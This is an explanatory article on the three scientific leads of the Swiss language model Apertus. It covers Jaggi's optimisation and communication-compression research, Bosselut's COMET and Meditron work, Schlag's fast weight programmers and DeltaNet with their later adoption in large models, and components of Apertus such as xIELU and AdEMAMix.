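# Imanol Schlag, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut: the leads of the Swiss language model Apertus

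## The Swiss AI Initiative and the earlier research of Jaggi and Bosselut

Imanol Schlag, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut are computer scientists who lead the language model work of the Swiss AI Initiative. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, started this research programme in December 2023 to build large AI models on public infrastructure. Schlag is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center in Zurich, and Jaggi and Bosselut are professors at EPFL in Lausanne. Their joint project is Apertus, a family of language models. The Initiative released the first Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in July 2026.

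A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network predicts tokens in a huge amount of raw text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which is much shorter, teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend.

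Developers differ in how much of this they let others see. With a closed model, users can send questions, but the company keeps the weights. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model, but its developer does not release the training data or the full training code. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and data that others can reconstruct. For many users, open-weight and fully open models are interchangeable, since a hospital, for example, can run either on its own machines. But outsiders need the training data to establish whether a model was trained on a particular archive, or how much of that data was in German.

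Supporters of a public Swiss model gave several reasons for building one. In the launch announcement, EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), ETH's vice president for research, Christian Wolfrum, argued that science should not leave the field to a few multinationals, and tied the project to "Switzerland's digital sovereignty". EPFL's provost, Jan Hesthaven, wanted everyone to be able to understand how the models were made and from what data. Jaggi gave a linguistic reason in EPFL's *Switzerland and AI* (2025), saying that English made up around 90% of the data behind Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Bosselut described the aim to Herzog (2025), in *Apertus*, as "democratising AI", and the abstract of a talk by Schlag at SUPSI (2026), a university of applied sciences in southern Switzerland, again lists opaque data, few languages and proprietary control as problems.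 A country could get a good deal of sovereignty by downloading an open-weight model and running it at home, but to know the training data and choose its languages, it would have to pretrain a new model from scratch.

### How the Initiative began

In the launch announcement of December 2023, the two schools pledged ten million GPU hours over twelve months on Alps, the new supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used to train neural networks, and a single one would need more than 1,100 years to supply that many hours. Alps has over 10,000 GPUs, which could in principle supply about 88 million GPU hours a year, so the pledge was roughly a ninth of the machine's annual capacity.

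The announcement named no sum of money. The CHF 20 million now usually cited alongside the GPU hours came later. According to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the Board, which supervises both schools, allotted it for 2025 to 2028, around the time the schools founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the Initiative. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences, one of the partners, dates the Initiative's inception to August 2023 in *CAI contributes to Swiss Open LLM release*, so some of the organising evidently preceded the public launch.

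Besides language models, the schools wanted models for medicine, robotics and climate science, and more than 75 professors had signed up by the launch. According to its website, the Swiss AI Initiative is divided into "verticals" and "horizontals". Five verticals each build a model for a field: the sciences, health, education, climate and sustainability, and robotics with first-person vision. The horizontals, which the website counts as five but lists as six, deal with matters common to all large models, such as security, alignment with human aims, and the tools for training at scale. Each area has scientific leads who are responsible for its progress. Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag are the leads for the horizontal "Advanced LLMs".

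A steering committee, in which ETH and EPFL have equal voting power, appoints the leads and decides on resources and direction. Jaggi and Bosselut sit on it and Schlag does not, so two of the three have a say over the whole programme as well as their own part. Schlag was also the last of the three to arrive. By his account, he came to ETH Zurich as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2023 and joined the ETH AI Center in February 2024, two months after the Initiative's launch. Until then he had worked on neural architectures, mainly fast weight programmers, which are networks that rewrite some of their own weights as they process input. EPFL's initial contribution to the Initiative drew on older work from two separate sources.

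### Jaggi: optimisation on a budget

Jaggi took a master's degree in mathematics at ETH Zurich and a doctorate in machine learning and optimisation there in 2011, according to EPFL's *Martin Jaggi*, and then held research posts in Zurich, Berkeley and Paris. EPFL hired him in 2016, and he heads its Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory. Optimisation is the search for the numbers that make some measure of error as small as possible, and training a model is essentially such a search.

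In Paris Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, went back to a method that Frank and Wolfe had published in 1956. Suppose one wants to minimise a convex function f (one shaped like a bowl, with no false bottoms) over a bounded convex set D of permitted solutions. The usual recipe takes a step downhill and, if the step has left D, projects the point back to the nearest permitted one. That projection can cost more than all the rest. The Frank-Wolfe method avoids it:

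1. At the current point x, compute the gradient, which gives the slope of f in every direction, and treat f as if it were a flat surface with that slope.
2. Find the point s in D where this flat surface is lowest.
3. Move part of the way towards s. The new point is (1 − γ)x + γs, where γ = 2/(k + 2) and k counts the steps from zero.

So the method moves all the way to s in the first step, two thirds of the way in the second, half in the third, and so on. Each new point lies on the line between two permitted points, so it is also permitted because the set is convex. Each step adds at most one new ingredient s to the mixture, so the solution stays simple. It might be a vector with few non-zero entries, or a matrix of low rank, which can be described by a few columns and rows.

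Jaggi's own contribution was largely a way to bound how far a solution x still is from the best one, x*. The true distance is f(x) − f(x*), but in practice nobody knows f(x*). The quantity g(x), the largest value of ⟨x − s, ∇f(x)⟩ over all s in D, is never smaller than that distance, and step 2 produces it as a by-product. Jaggi proved that within K steps the method reaches a point where g is at most a constant divided by K + 2, even if step 2 is solved only approximately. He also proved a lower bound on the error of solutions with few non-zero entries. When minimizing the sum of squares of n non-negative numbers that add up to one, a solution with only k non-zero entries misses the optimum by at least 1/k − 1/n, whatever the algorithm. With a hundred numbers and ten non-zero entries, the error is therefore at least 0.09.

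None of these guarantees applies to neural networks, whose error functions are not convex. The later work still follows the same approach of finding the most time-consuming operation, replacing it with a faster approximation, and establishing what is lost by approximating. From 2014, that operation was communication between machines.

Jaggi, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent*, put the delay for reading a computer's main memory at about 100 nanoseconds and the delay for sending data over an ordinary network at about 250,000 nanoseconds. A training method whose machines exchange updates after every small batch of examples therefore spends much of its time waiting. Their method, CoCoA, divides the training examples among the machines. Each machine takes many steps on its own examples, updating its local copy of the model after each step,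 and then sends a single vector with the total change. Taking H steps between messages reduces communication by a factor of H compared with sending every step.

To keep the machines from undoing each other's work, CoCoA solves the problem in its dual form, which has one variable per training example, so no two machines ever alter the same variable. In the 2014 paper's experiments, it reached a given accuracy on average 25 times as fast as the mini-batch methods of the day. Jaggi and Virginia Smith contributed equally to that paper. In *CoCoA*, Smith, Forte and colleagues (2016), with Jaggi by then at EPFL, widened the class of problems the method covers. The 2014 analysis was confined to convex problems, such as logistic regression.

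The difficulty is greater with deep networks. When many machines, or workers, train copies of one network, each computes a gradient with as many entries as the network has parameters, and they must average their gradients before the next step. Workers can reduce the traffic by sending only the k largest entries. In *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018) analysed what happens if each worker also keeps the unsent remainder and adds it to its next gradient, so that unsent entries are delayed rather than lost. For example, if the gradient is (5, 1, 2) and the worker can send only one entry, it sends the 5 and keeps (0, 1, 2). If the next gradient is (0, 1, 2), the sum is (0, 2, 4) and the worker sends the 4.

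Stich and colleagues proved that this scheme eventually converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. Discarding the unsent entries instead can multiply the number of steps by the ratio of all entries to sent ones. The proof covered strongly convex functions and a single sequential process. They did not yet have a guarantee for parallel training, which they described as the main application.

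A year later, Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2019), in *PowerSGD*, arranged the gradient of each layer as a matrix M and approximated it by the product of two thin matrices, P and Q. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries and a rank of two, workers send 4,000 numbers instead of a million. The best such approximation takes too long to compute, so PowerSGD makes one rough attempt per training step, starting from the previous one. It multiplies M by the old Q to get P, makes the columns of P orthogonal, and multiplies the transpose of M by P to get the new Q. Since gradients change slowly on average, the approximation improves over successive steps. The workers keep the remainder in memory, as in the 2018 scheme. Because the compression consists of multiplications, they can average the compressed matrices directly, in pairs and then pairs of pairs, which many rival schemes do not allow.

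On a standard image task with 16 GPUs, ordinary training sent 1,023 megabytes in each pass through the data and classified 94.3% of the test images correctly. Rank-two PowerSGD sent 8 megabytes and got 94.4%. Communication fell by more than 99%, but the time per batch fell by only 23%, because the GPUs still had to compute the gradients. On a small language model of an older type, where communication had taken a bigger share of the time, the time per batch fell by 55%. The compression needed rank four to match the uncompressed quality on that model.

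These results are experimental, and *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) has since proved that PowerSGD does not always converge and presented a corrected version. Jaggi wrote the 2013 paper alone and was a joint lead author of the 2014 one. He is listed last on the two compression papers, as the head of a laboratory usually is, and EPFL's *Martin Jaggi, Associate Professor* lists all his co-authors on them as former members of his group.

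### Bosselut: knowledge inside language models

While Jaggi worked on training networks efficiently, Bosselut studied what knowledge trained language models contain. According to his own page, Bosselut studied electrical engineering at McGill University in Montreal, wrote his doctorate at the University of Washington with Yejin Choi, and was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford before joining EPFL, where he leads the natural language processing group. He also worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, where his best-known early system originated.

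People seldom write down commonsense knowledge, such as that a nap gives you energy, so programs that extract facts from text find little of it. Researchers had collected it by hand as triples of subject, relation and object, such as ("take a nap", Causes, "have energy"). In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) had a language model write the missing triples. They trained OpenAI's first GPT model further on two existing collections, ATOMIC (877,000 triples about everyday events) and ConceptNet (general concepts). The model learned to produce the object word by word from the subject and relation, so it could answer for subjects that no collection contained.

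Human judges accepted 77.5% of the model's first answers for ATOMIC and 91.7% for ConceptNet. They accepted 86.2% of the ATOMIC entries that people had written. When the model had to give ten answers for each ATOMIC prompt, its acceptance rate fell to about 56%.

Bosselut and colleagues also trained the same network without GPT's pretraining, and this comparison is more informative than the paper's main result. On ConceptNet, the score dropped to 83.5%. The training triples contained only one fact about mangoes, that they are used for salsa. From this, the network without pretraining generated the claim that a mango is a spice. COMET generated the claim that it is a fruit, which it can only have got from the ordinary text used to pretrain GPT. Of the ConceptNet triples COMET generated, 59% were new, but fewer than 4% had an object that the collection lacked, and some only shortened a known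 triple. Still, the experiment gave good evidence that pretraining leaves usable knowledge in a model and that a modest amount of further training can bring it out.

### Meditron-70B

The two lines of research came together in medicine. In November 2023, days before the launch of the Initiative, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) presented two medical language models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, in *MEDITRON-70B*. Jaggi and Bosselut are the last two of the twenty authors. Jaggi's name is marked "equal supervision", which presumably applies to Bosselut too, since the phrase implies more than one supervisor. Bosselut is also one of the two contact authors. Their role was therefore to direct the work. Two of Jaggi's doctoral students, Matteo Pagliardini and Simin Fan, are also authors.

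The team continued pretraining Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, on a corpus of 48.1 billion tokens. Nearly nine tenths of the corpus was full medical papers, and most of the rest was abstracts. A very small share came from about 46,000 clinical guidelines, which give practitioners evidence-based recommendations. About 1% was general text of the kind probably already in Llama-2's training data, which the team included because a model trained on only one subject tends to get worse at others.

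Training a model of this size on a university cluster raised the same problem as Jaggi's earlier papers. The cluster had 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 16 machines, with fast links inside each machine and slower ones between them. The team extended Nvidia's training software, Megatron-LM, into a library called Megatron-LLM, which supported the Llama models, and split the work in three ways. Eight GPUs shared the arithmetic of each layer, eight such groups each held a different set of consecutive layers, and two complete copies of the model trained on different text (8 × 8 × 2 = 128). The run processed 40,200 tokens a second, about 42% of the chips' theoretical peak and in line with comparable runs elsewhere. At that speed, one pass through the training text takes just under two weeks, or about 41,000 GPU hours. The Initiative's first allocation on Alps was more than two hundred times as many GPU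 hours, on newer chips.

The 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.2% on four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Across the benchmarks it beat GPT-3.5 and came within 5% of GPT-4 and 10% of Google's Med-PaLM-2, although the team took the commercial models' scores from other papers. To measure what the medical text added, the fair comparison is with Llama-2. After both models had trained on each test's practice questions, Meditron averaged 69.0% and Llama-2 67.2%. When each model reasoned through every question five times and the majority answer counted, the averages were 72.0% and 69.2%. Llama-2 stayed slightly ahead on one test, a medical selection from the general MMLU benchmark. The continued pretraining therefore raised the average by two or three points, and most of the performance came from Llama-2.

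Hernández Cano and colleagues advised against using the model in medical practice without much more testing, including randomised trials. They published the weights, the training library and the code for collecting the data. Only eight of the sixteen guideline sources allowed redistribution, so the team released the texts from those eight, along with the programs that had gathered all sixteen so that others could rebuild the collection. This nearly met the standard of a fully open model, but only for the medical training. Meta had not released the training data for the underlying model, so the team had to use a public imitation of it for the 1% of their own data that was general text.

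## Schlag's research on fast weight programmers

Imanol Schlag studied computer science at FHNW, a university of applied sciences in north-western Switzerland, and artificial intelligence at the University of St Andrews. In 2023 he completed a doctorate under Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano. He also interned at Microsoft Research, Google Research and Meta's research laboratory FAIR, according to *Dr. Imanol Schlag*, a speaker biography from the Swiss music festival m4music.

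Schlag worked on network design, especially on how a model stores information from the text it has already processed, whereas Jaggi had looked for ways to make training more efficient and Bosselut had studied the knowledge contained in trained models. Schlag's best-known paper, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), connects a recent kind of language model with an idea Schmidhuber had published thirty years earlier, and repairs a weakness they share.

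### Linear attention and fast weights

Nearly all LLMs are Transformers, networks in which each token receives information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For every token, the network computes three vectors, or lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The value is like a stored item, the key is its label, and the query is matched against the labels. Ordinary attention scores every earlier key against the current query with exp(k·q), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then divides each score by the sum of all scores and uses the results as weights to average the values. Turning scores into weights this way is called softmax.

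The thousandth token therefore needs a thousand comparisons, and the ten-thousandth needs ten thousand. A text of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons in all, and a text twice as long takes about 200 million. The model must also keep every token's key and value in memory until it finishes reading or writing.

In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed a cheaper version, linear attention. It replaces exp(k·q) with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ is some simple function of a single vector. If one leaves out the division by the sum, the output is the total of vᵢ(φ(kᵢ)·φ(q)) over all tokens i. The factor φ(q) is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum, and what remains inside is a matrix W that does not depend on the query at all. For each new token, the model then does the following:

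1. It computes q, k and v.
2. It writes to the matrix, replacing W with W + vφ(k)ᵀ. The added term is an outer product, a table of every entry of v times every entry of φ(k).
3. It reads from the matrix by computing Wφ(q).

W stays the same size however long the text becomes. If each key and each value has 64 entries, W contains 4,096 numbers. Storing the keys and values of 100,000 tokens separately would take 12.8 million numbers.

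Schmidhuber had described the second step in the early 1990s. A slow network, which learns by gradient descent, controls a fast network whose weights change at every step of the input. The slow network produces two patterns of activity, whose outer product updates the fast weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out that these patterns are what people now call keys and values. A linear Transformer is therefore a fast weight programmer. Its slow network consists of the parts that compute q, k and v, whose weights are fixed after training, and its fast network is W, which the model updates as it reads.

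The equivalence is exact for the central rule, and linear attention adds only the function φ and the division. Katharopoulos and colleagues had reached the same rule by simplifying softmax, so the equivalence does not establish that one line of work descended from the other. It was useful mainly because it raised the question of whether there are better rules. If the slow network writes a program for the fast one, then "add this outer product" is only one possible instruction.

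### The capacity limit and the delta rule

Addition goes wrong when a key that already has a value receives a new one. For example, let φ leave the keys unchanged, let keys have two entries, and let each value be a single number. W is then a row of two numbers, starting at (0, 0). Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) makes W equal to (5, 0). Suppose a new value, 2, later appears in the text for the same key. Addition makes W equal to (7, 0), so a query for (1, 0) returns 7, a number that never occurred in the text.

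Different keys can also interfere with each other. If only the value 5 is stored, at the key (1, 0), a query for the new key (0.6, 0.8) returns 0.6 × 5 = 3, although the text has not yet given that key a value. Keys avoid interference only if they are at right angles to one another. A two-dimensional space has room for two such directions, and a 64-dimensional space has room for 64. If a text contains more associations than that, some of them must interfere. Softmax attention avoids this limit by storing every key and value separately, which is also why it needs more memory and computation.

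Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber changed the writing step to

W + β(v − Wφ(k))φ(k)ᵀ.

The model computes Wφ(k), the value W currently returns for the key, subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference to write, and the slow network computes it for each token. In the example, W returns 5 and the new value is 2, so the difference is −3, and with β = 1 the matrix changes from (5, 0) to (2, 0). A query for (1, 0) now returns 2. With β = 0.5 it would return 3.5. This update rule is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 as a way to train simple networks, and a linear Transformer that uses it is called a DeltaNet.

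The delta rule also handles overlapping keys better, but it doesn't increase W's capacity. If W is again (5, 0) and 2 is stored under the key (0.6, 0.8), addition changes W to (6.2, 1.6), which returns 5 instead of 2 for the new key and 6.2 instead of 5 for the old one. Before the update, W returns 3 for the new key, so the delta rule applies a correction of −1 and W becomes (4.4, −0.8). The new key then returns 2, and the old one returns 4.4 instead of 5. If the text repeats both facts, further corrections bring W closer and closer to (5, −1.25), which returns both values exactly, whereas addition only makes the numbers larger. With a third key, there is generally no two-dimensional W that returns all three values exactly.

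To enlarge the memory, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed a different φ, called deterministic parameter-free projection (DPFP), which multiplies pairs of entries in the key to make a longer vector. A key of 64 entries becomes one of 128, 256 or more, and W grows in proportion.

### What the 2021 experiments found

The first experiments were artificial retrieval tasks. A model read a list of between 20 and 600 different keys, each with a value, and then had to return the value for one of them. Linear attention with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 keys, close to the theoretical limit. With a longer φ, errors began at a higher number of keys. In a second task, the model read 40 pairs drawn from only 20 keys, so some keys reappeared with new values. The delta rule learned this task best, ahead of plain addition and a related rule from Schlag's earlier work.

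The English-to-German translation results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation. An ordinary Transformer scored 27.7 and simple linear attention 26.8. DPFP scored slightly higher than linear attention, with 26.9 for vectors of 256 entries and 27.1 for 512. The Performer, a rival method that approximates softmax with random numbers, scored 25.3 with 256 entries but matched the ordinary Transformer with 512. This experiment compared versions of φ under the additive rule, so it did not test the delta rule.

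The experiment that bears on DeltaNet tested language modelling on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. With about 40 million parameters, the ordinary Transformer reached a perplexity of 33.0 on the validation text, linear attention 37.1 and the delta rule 34.1. With about 90 million, the figures were 27.9, 31.1 and 29.7.

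The delta rule closed almost three quarters of the gap to softmax in the smaller model and somewhat less than half of it in the larger one. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had deliberately made the memories too small. In the smaller model, each memory had 16-dimensional keys and handled 256 tokens. Correcting old entries ought to help most under these conditions. The results showed that the rule worked, but two small models were not enough to show whether its advantage would hold at the size of a useful LLM.

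Several of Schlag's later papers extended the idea. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Irie, Schlag and colleagues tried more elaborate slow and fast networks. A year later, in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, the same group merged the two networks into a single matrix. This matrix produces the keys, values and β for its own delta-rule update, so it keeps changing itself as it reads, even after training.

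*Large Language Model Programs* (2023), which Schlag wrote with researchers at Meta, describes a way to use an existing LLM without changing its architecture. An ordinary computer program calls the LLM many times and shows it only the information needed for the current step. In a question-answering example, the program had the LLM first select relevant paragraphs and then reason from them, which improved on the usual step-by-step prompting by 6.4% without further training. The paper was Schlag's first substantial work on using LLMs rather than building them.

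### From DeltaNet to Qwen and Kimi

For three years few others used DeltaNet, because it was slow to train. The delta rule's correction at token 500 depends on what W returns after token 499, so the 2021 code processed the text one token at a time. GPUs multiply large matrices quickly but leave most of their capacity unused on long chains of small steps like these. The additive rule doesn't have this problem, because a program can compute the contributions of all tokens at once.

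Yang, Wang and colleagues removed most of this chain in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024). They noted that W is always a sum of outer products uᵢkᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is the correction written at token i. In the example with two keys, the corrections are 5 and −1, and 5 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) gives the matrix (4.4, −0.8). Each correction depends on the earlier ones only through the overlaps between keys. The algorithm cuts the text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, computes all the overlaps within a chunk in one matrix multiplication, and then solves for all the chunk's corrections together. Only the step from one chunk to the next remains sequential. The mathematics comes from a 1985 method for multiplying many matrices of a special form.

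Yang, Wang and colleagues also changed how the layer scales its keys. The 2021 version scaled each key so that its entries added up to one, which turns (0.6, 0.8) into roughly (0.43, 0.57). A write with β = 1 then corrects only about half the error. They scaled keys to length one instead, so that a write with β = 1 replaces the old value completely. In models with 340 million parameters, this change alone lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0, about as much as the delta rule had lowered it in Schlag's small model.

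A DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 16.87 on Wikipedia text, almost the same as a Transformer's 16.85. It was much worse on a test of extracting facts from web pages, where it got 49.5% right and the Transformer got 66.6%. When Yang, Wang and colleagues used softmax attention in two of the layers, the score rose to 71.0%. A DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 59.8% on six benchmarks, against 62.3% for a Transformer trained with the same settings. On this evidence, DeltaNet could not replace softmax attention, but a mixture of the two could beat either alone.

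The delta rule also corrects only one key at a time. When a text moves to a new subject, everything stored under the other keys stays in W and interferes with retrieval. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) added a forgetting factor α, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the old contents of W at each token. The layer behaves like DeltaNet when α is near 1 and clears almost all of its memory when α is near 0.

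In their tests, DeltaNet found a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens of filler 98.8% of the time and the gated version 91.8%, so forgetting did some harm. In a harder test with a number hidden in 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet found it 18.6% of the time and the gated version 92.2%. Mamba2, a competing design that has the forgetting factor but no delta rule, found it 56.2% of the time, so both mechanisms contribute.

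This gated version is the one large developers adopted. Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, used it in 2025 in the 80-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Next. Marie (2026) pointed out in *Qwen3.5* that Qwen3-Next did worse than Qwen's older 32-billion-parameter model, though Qwen3-Next had also trained on less than half as many tokens. Qwen nevertheless kept the design. According to its model card, the largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters and 60 layers, arranged in groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of ordinary attention with a gate. Qwen reports the same three-to-one pattern for the 92 layers of its later 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8.

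Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, refined the forgetting mechanism in *Kimi Linear* (2025). Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces Gated DeltaNet's single forgetting factor with a separate one for each row of the memory, so a model can drop some kinds of information and keep others. They trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid and a comparison model with full attention in the same way, and the hybrid did better on every task they tested. It needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and it generated output up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens. Songlin Yang, the first author of both 2024 papers, co-wrote *Kimi Linear*.

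Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company ranked it behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the others it tested. According to Moonshot AI's model card, 69 of K3's 93 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention. The company estimates that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but it attributes this gain to several changes together, so the delta rule's contribution cannot be determined from this figure.

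*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on another large model, makes a narrower comparison. In trials with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi's version raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Both versions contain the delta rule, so the gain is evidence for the finer forgetting. The evidence that the rule itself helps at scale is at best indirect. Two developers use it in about three quarters of the layers of their largest models, and they would have had good reason to drop it if it didn't help.

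### Who invented DeltaNet?

In slides for *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a 2026 talk, Schlag wrote "I invented the DeltaNet" and described it as a network used in some of the strongest open-weight models. That description is fair if it includes networks derived from DeltaNet. Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 are among the strongest open-weight models, and most of their attention layers are based on the delta rule, but neither uses the original 2021 network. Both depend on a forgetting factor that Schlag did not add, and probably on the 2024 training method or something close to it. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh wrote that DeltaNet had received little attention until that method existed.

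The word "I" is harder to defend, because Schlag and Kazuki Irie are marked as equal contributors to the 2021 paper, and Schmidhuber, the third author, had originated the fast weights it builds on. The update rule was sixty years old, as the three acknowledged. The invention was still not trivial, since nobody had turned linear attention into a memory that corrects itself in this way, with a learned β for every token. Later papers consistently cite the 2021 work as the origin of DeltaNet. Schlag also has some basis for a personal claim, because the idea of removing an old association before writing a new one drew on an earlier paper of which he was the first author. "I co-invented the DeltaNet" would be accurate. The festival biography, unlike the slides, only lists DeltaNet among his research interests.

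Apertus 1.0, the first model Schlag helped to lead, uses ordinary softmax attention instead of DeltaNet. Its novelties are in other components, such as an activation function called xIELU. Keeping softmax attention was a reasonable choice because the project had only one large training run. The largest DeltaNet in the 2024 paper had 3 billion parameters and had done slightly worse than a comparable Transformer, while the larger Apertus model was to have 70 billion.

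## Building Apertus and dividing the work, 2024 to September 2025

In July 2025, when the Initiative's language model was in final testing, EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* described Schlag as leading the effort alongside Bosselut and Jaggi. The announcement of Apertus's release on 2 September listed Schlag as technical lead of the language model project, Jaggi as a member of the Initiative's steering committee, and Bosselut as co-lead of the Initiative. Public AI, which runs the service through which people outside Switzerland can use Apertus, repeated Schlag's and Bosselut's titles in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) but credited the model to "Imanol's team".

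Only Schlag's title refers to the model itself, so the three leads' titles don't show how they divided the work. The technical report on Apertus, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists all three under "Project Leadership" without giving any of them a separate task. It credits everyone else by area: pretraining, pretraining data, post-training, evaluations and infrastructure. None of the three leads appears in these lists, although two of the project's advisers are also listed under infrastructure.

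Of the 17 members of the core team, 11 give EPFL as their only affiliation, three give only ETH and three give both. Affiliation is a poor guide to who directed whom, so the EPFL majority does not show that Jaggi's and Bosselut's laboratories built most of the model. Allen Hao Huang, Dhia Garbaya and Juan García Giraldo are listed as EPFL members but have worked in Schlag's team. That team has research engineers for pretraining, post-training, applications and community work, as well as students with narrower projects. More than 30 master's students, doctoral students and postdocs from other groups, including Jaggi's and Bosselut's, work with it, and CSCS contributes several full-time employees.

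Judging by the staffing, Schlag appears to run the engineering team, while Jaggi's and Bosselut's laboratories supply many of the researchers and much of the research. The published credits do not show who chose the two model sizes, who set the rules on data, or who settled disagreements among the leads. The papers behind the model are better evidence of what each lead contributed.

### The model and its data

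Apertus has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. The team pretrained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 GPUs at a time. About 40% of the text was not in English, and most of that came from FineWeb-2, a public web-page dataset that Jaggi co-authored.

Towards the end of training, the team used more mathematics in the data mixture and selected documents more strictly. In 20 widely used languages, for example, it at first kept the third of FineWeb-2 documents that a classifier rated best, but only the best tenth for the last three trillion tokens. The team also collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, mostly court decisions, but left it out to keep pretraining neutral.

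### Schlag: the activation function xIELU

Besides attention, each Transformer layer has a part that processes every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Without the activation function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one.

Squared ReLU, a common choice, squares positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is zero for all negative inputs, so training learns nothing from them, and a unit that receives only negative inputs can stop learning for good. Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, started from the slope they wanted and integrated it to get the function:

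- xIELU(x) = αₚx² + 0.5x, if x is positive
- xIELU(x) = αₙ(eˣ − 1) − αₙx + 0.5x, if x is zero or negative

For positive inputs the slope is 2αₚx + 0.5, which keeps growing, as in squared ReLU. For negative inputs it is αₙ(eˣ − 1) + 0.5, which starts at 0.5 and falls below zero as the input becomes more negative. Each layer learns its own αₚ and αₙ. With both at their starting value of 0.8, the output is 4.2 for an input of 2, about −0.21 for −1 and about 0.14 for −3. Squared ReLU would return zero for both negative inputs.

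Huang and Schlag compared xIELU with squared ReLU and with SwiGLU, the activation used in Llama. In models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens, perplexity was 10.52 with SwiGLU, 10.35 with squared ReLU and 10.21 with xIELU. With 3 billion parameters, it was 9.71 with SwiGLU and 9.56 with xIELU. But the two larger models had about the same benchmark scores. The xIELU model did better on a test of physical common sense (72.7% against 71.4%) and worse on a test of pronoun resolution (58.1% against 60.4%). The case for xIELU was that it predicted text slightly better at the same size, and that its lead grew as training continued.

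The work has little to do with DeltaNet. Schlag shares the credit for it with Huang, the first author. The idea of a trainable slope that can become negative came from an activation function Huang had developed earlier.

### Jaggi's group: AdEMAMix and the learning-rate schedule

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. Because the gradient from a single batch is noisy, the standard optimiser, AdamW, updates the weights using a running average of gradients, m. At every step it replaces m with βm + (1 − β)g, where g is the new gradient. At the usual β of 0.9, the last six gradients or so make up half the average. At 0.9999, it takes nearly 7,000 to make up half, so the average reacts too slowly to recent changes.

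AdEMAMix keeps both averages. It updates each weight using m₁ + αm₂, where m₁ is the fast average and m₂ the slow one, and scales the step as AdamW does. In Apertus, α is 8. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens, and it did about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. Old gradients evidently stay useful for much longer than people had assumed.

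Jaggi's part in AdEMAMix is indirect. His doctoral student Pagliardini developed it with two Apple researchers during an internship at Apple, and Jaggi is not an author of the paper. He did write a comparison of optimisers with Semenov and Pagliardini, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite in support of AdEMAMix and some of its settings. The comparison came out in the same month as Apertus, so the team presumably knew the results before publication. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi thank Schlag for discussions in the acknowledgements.

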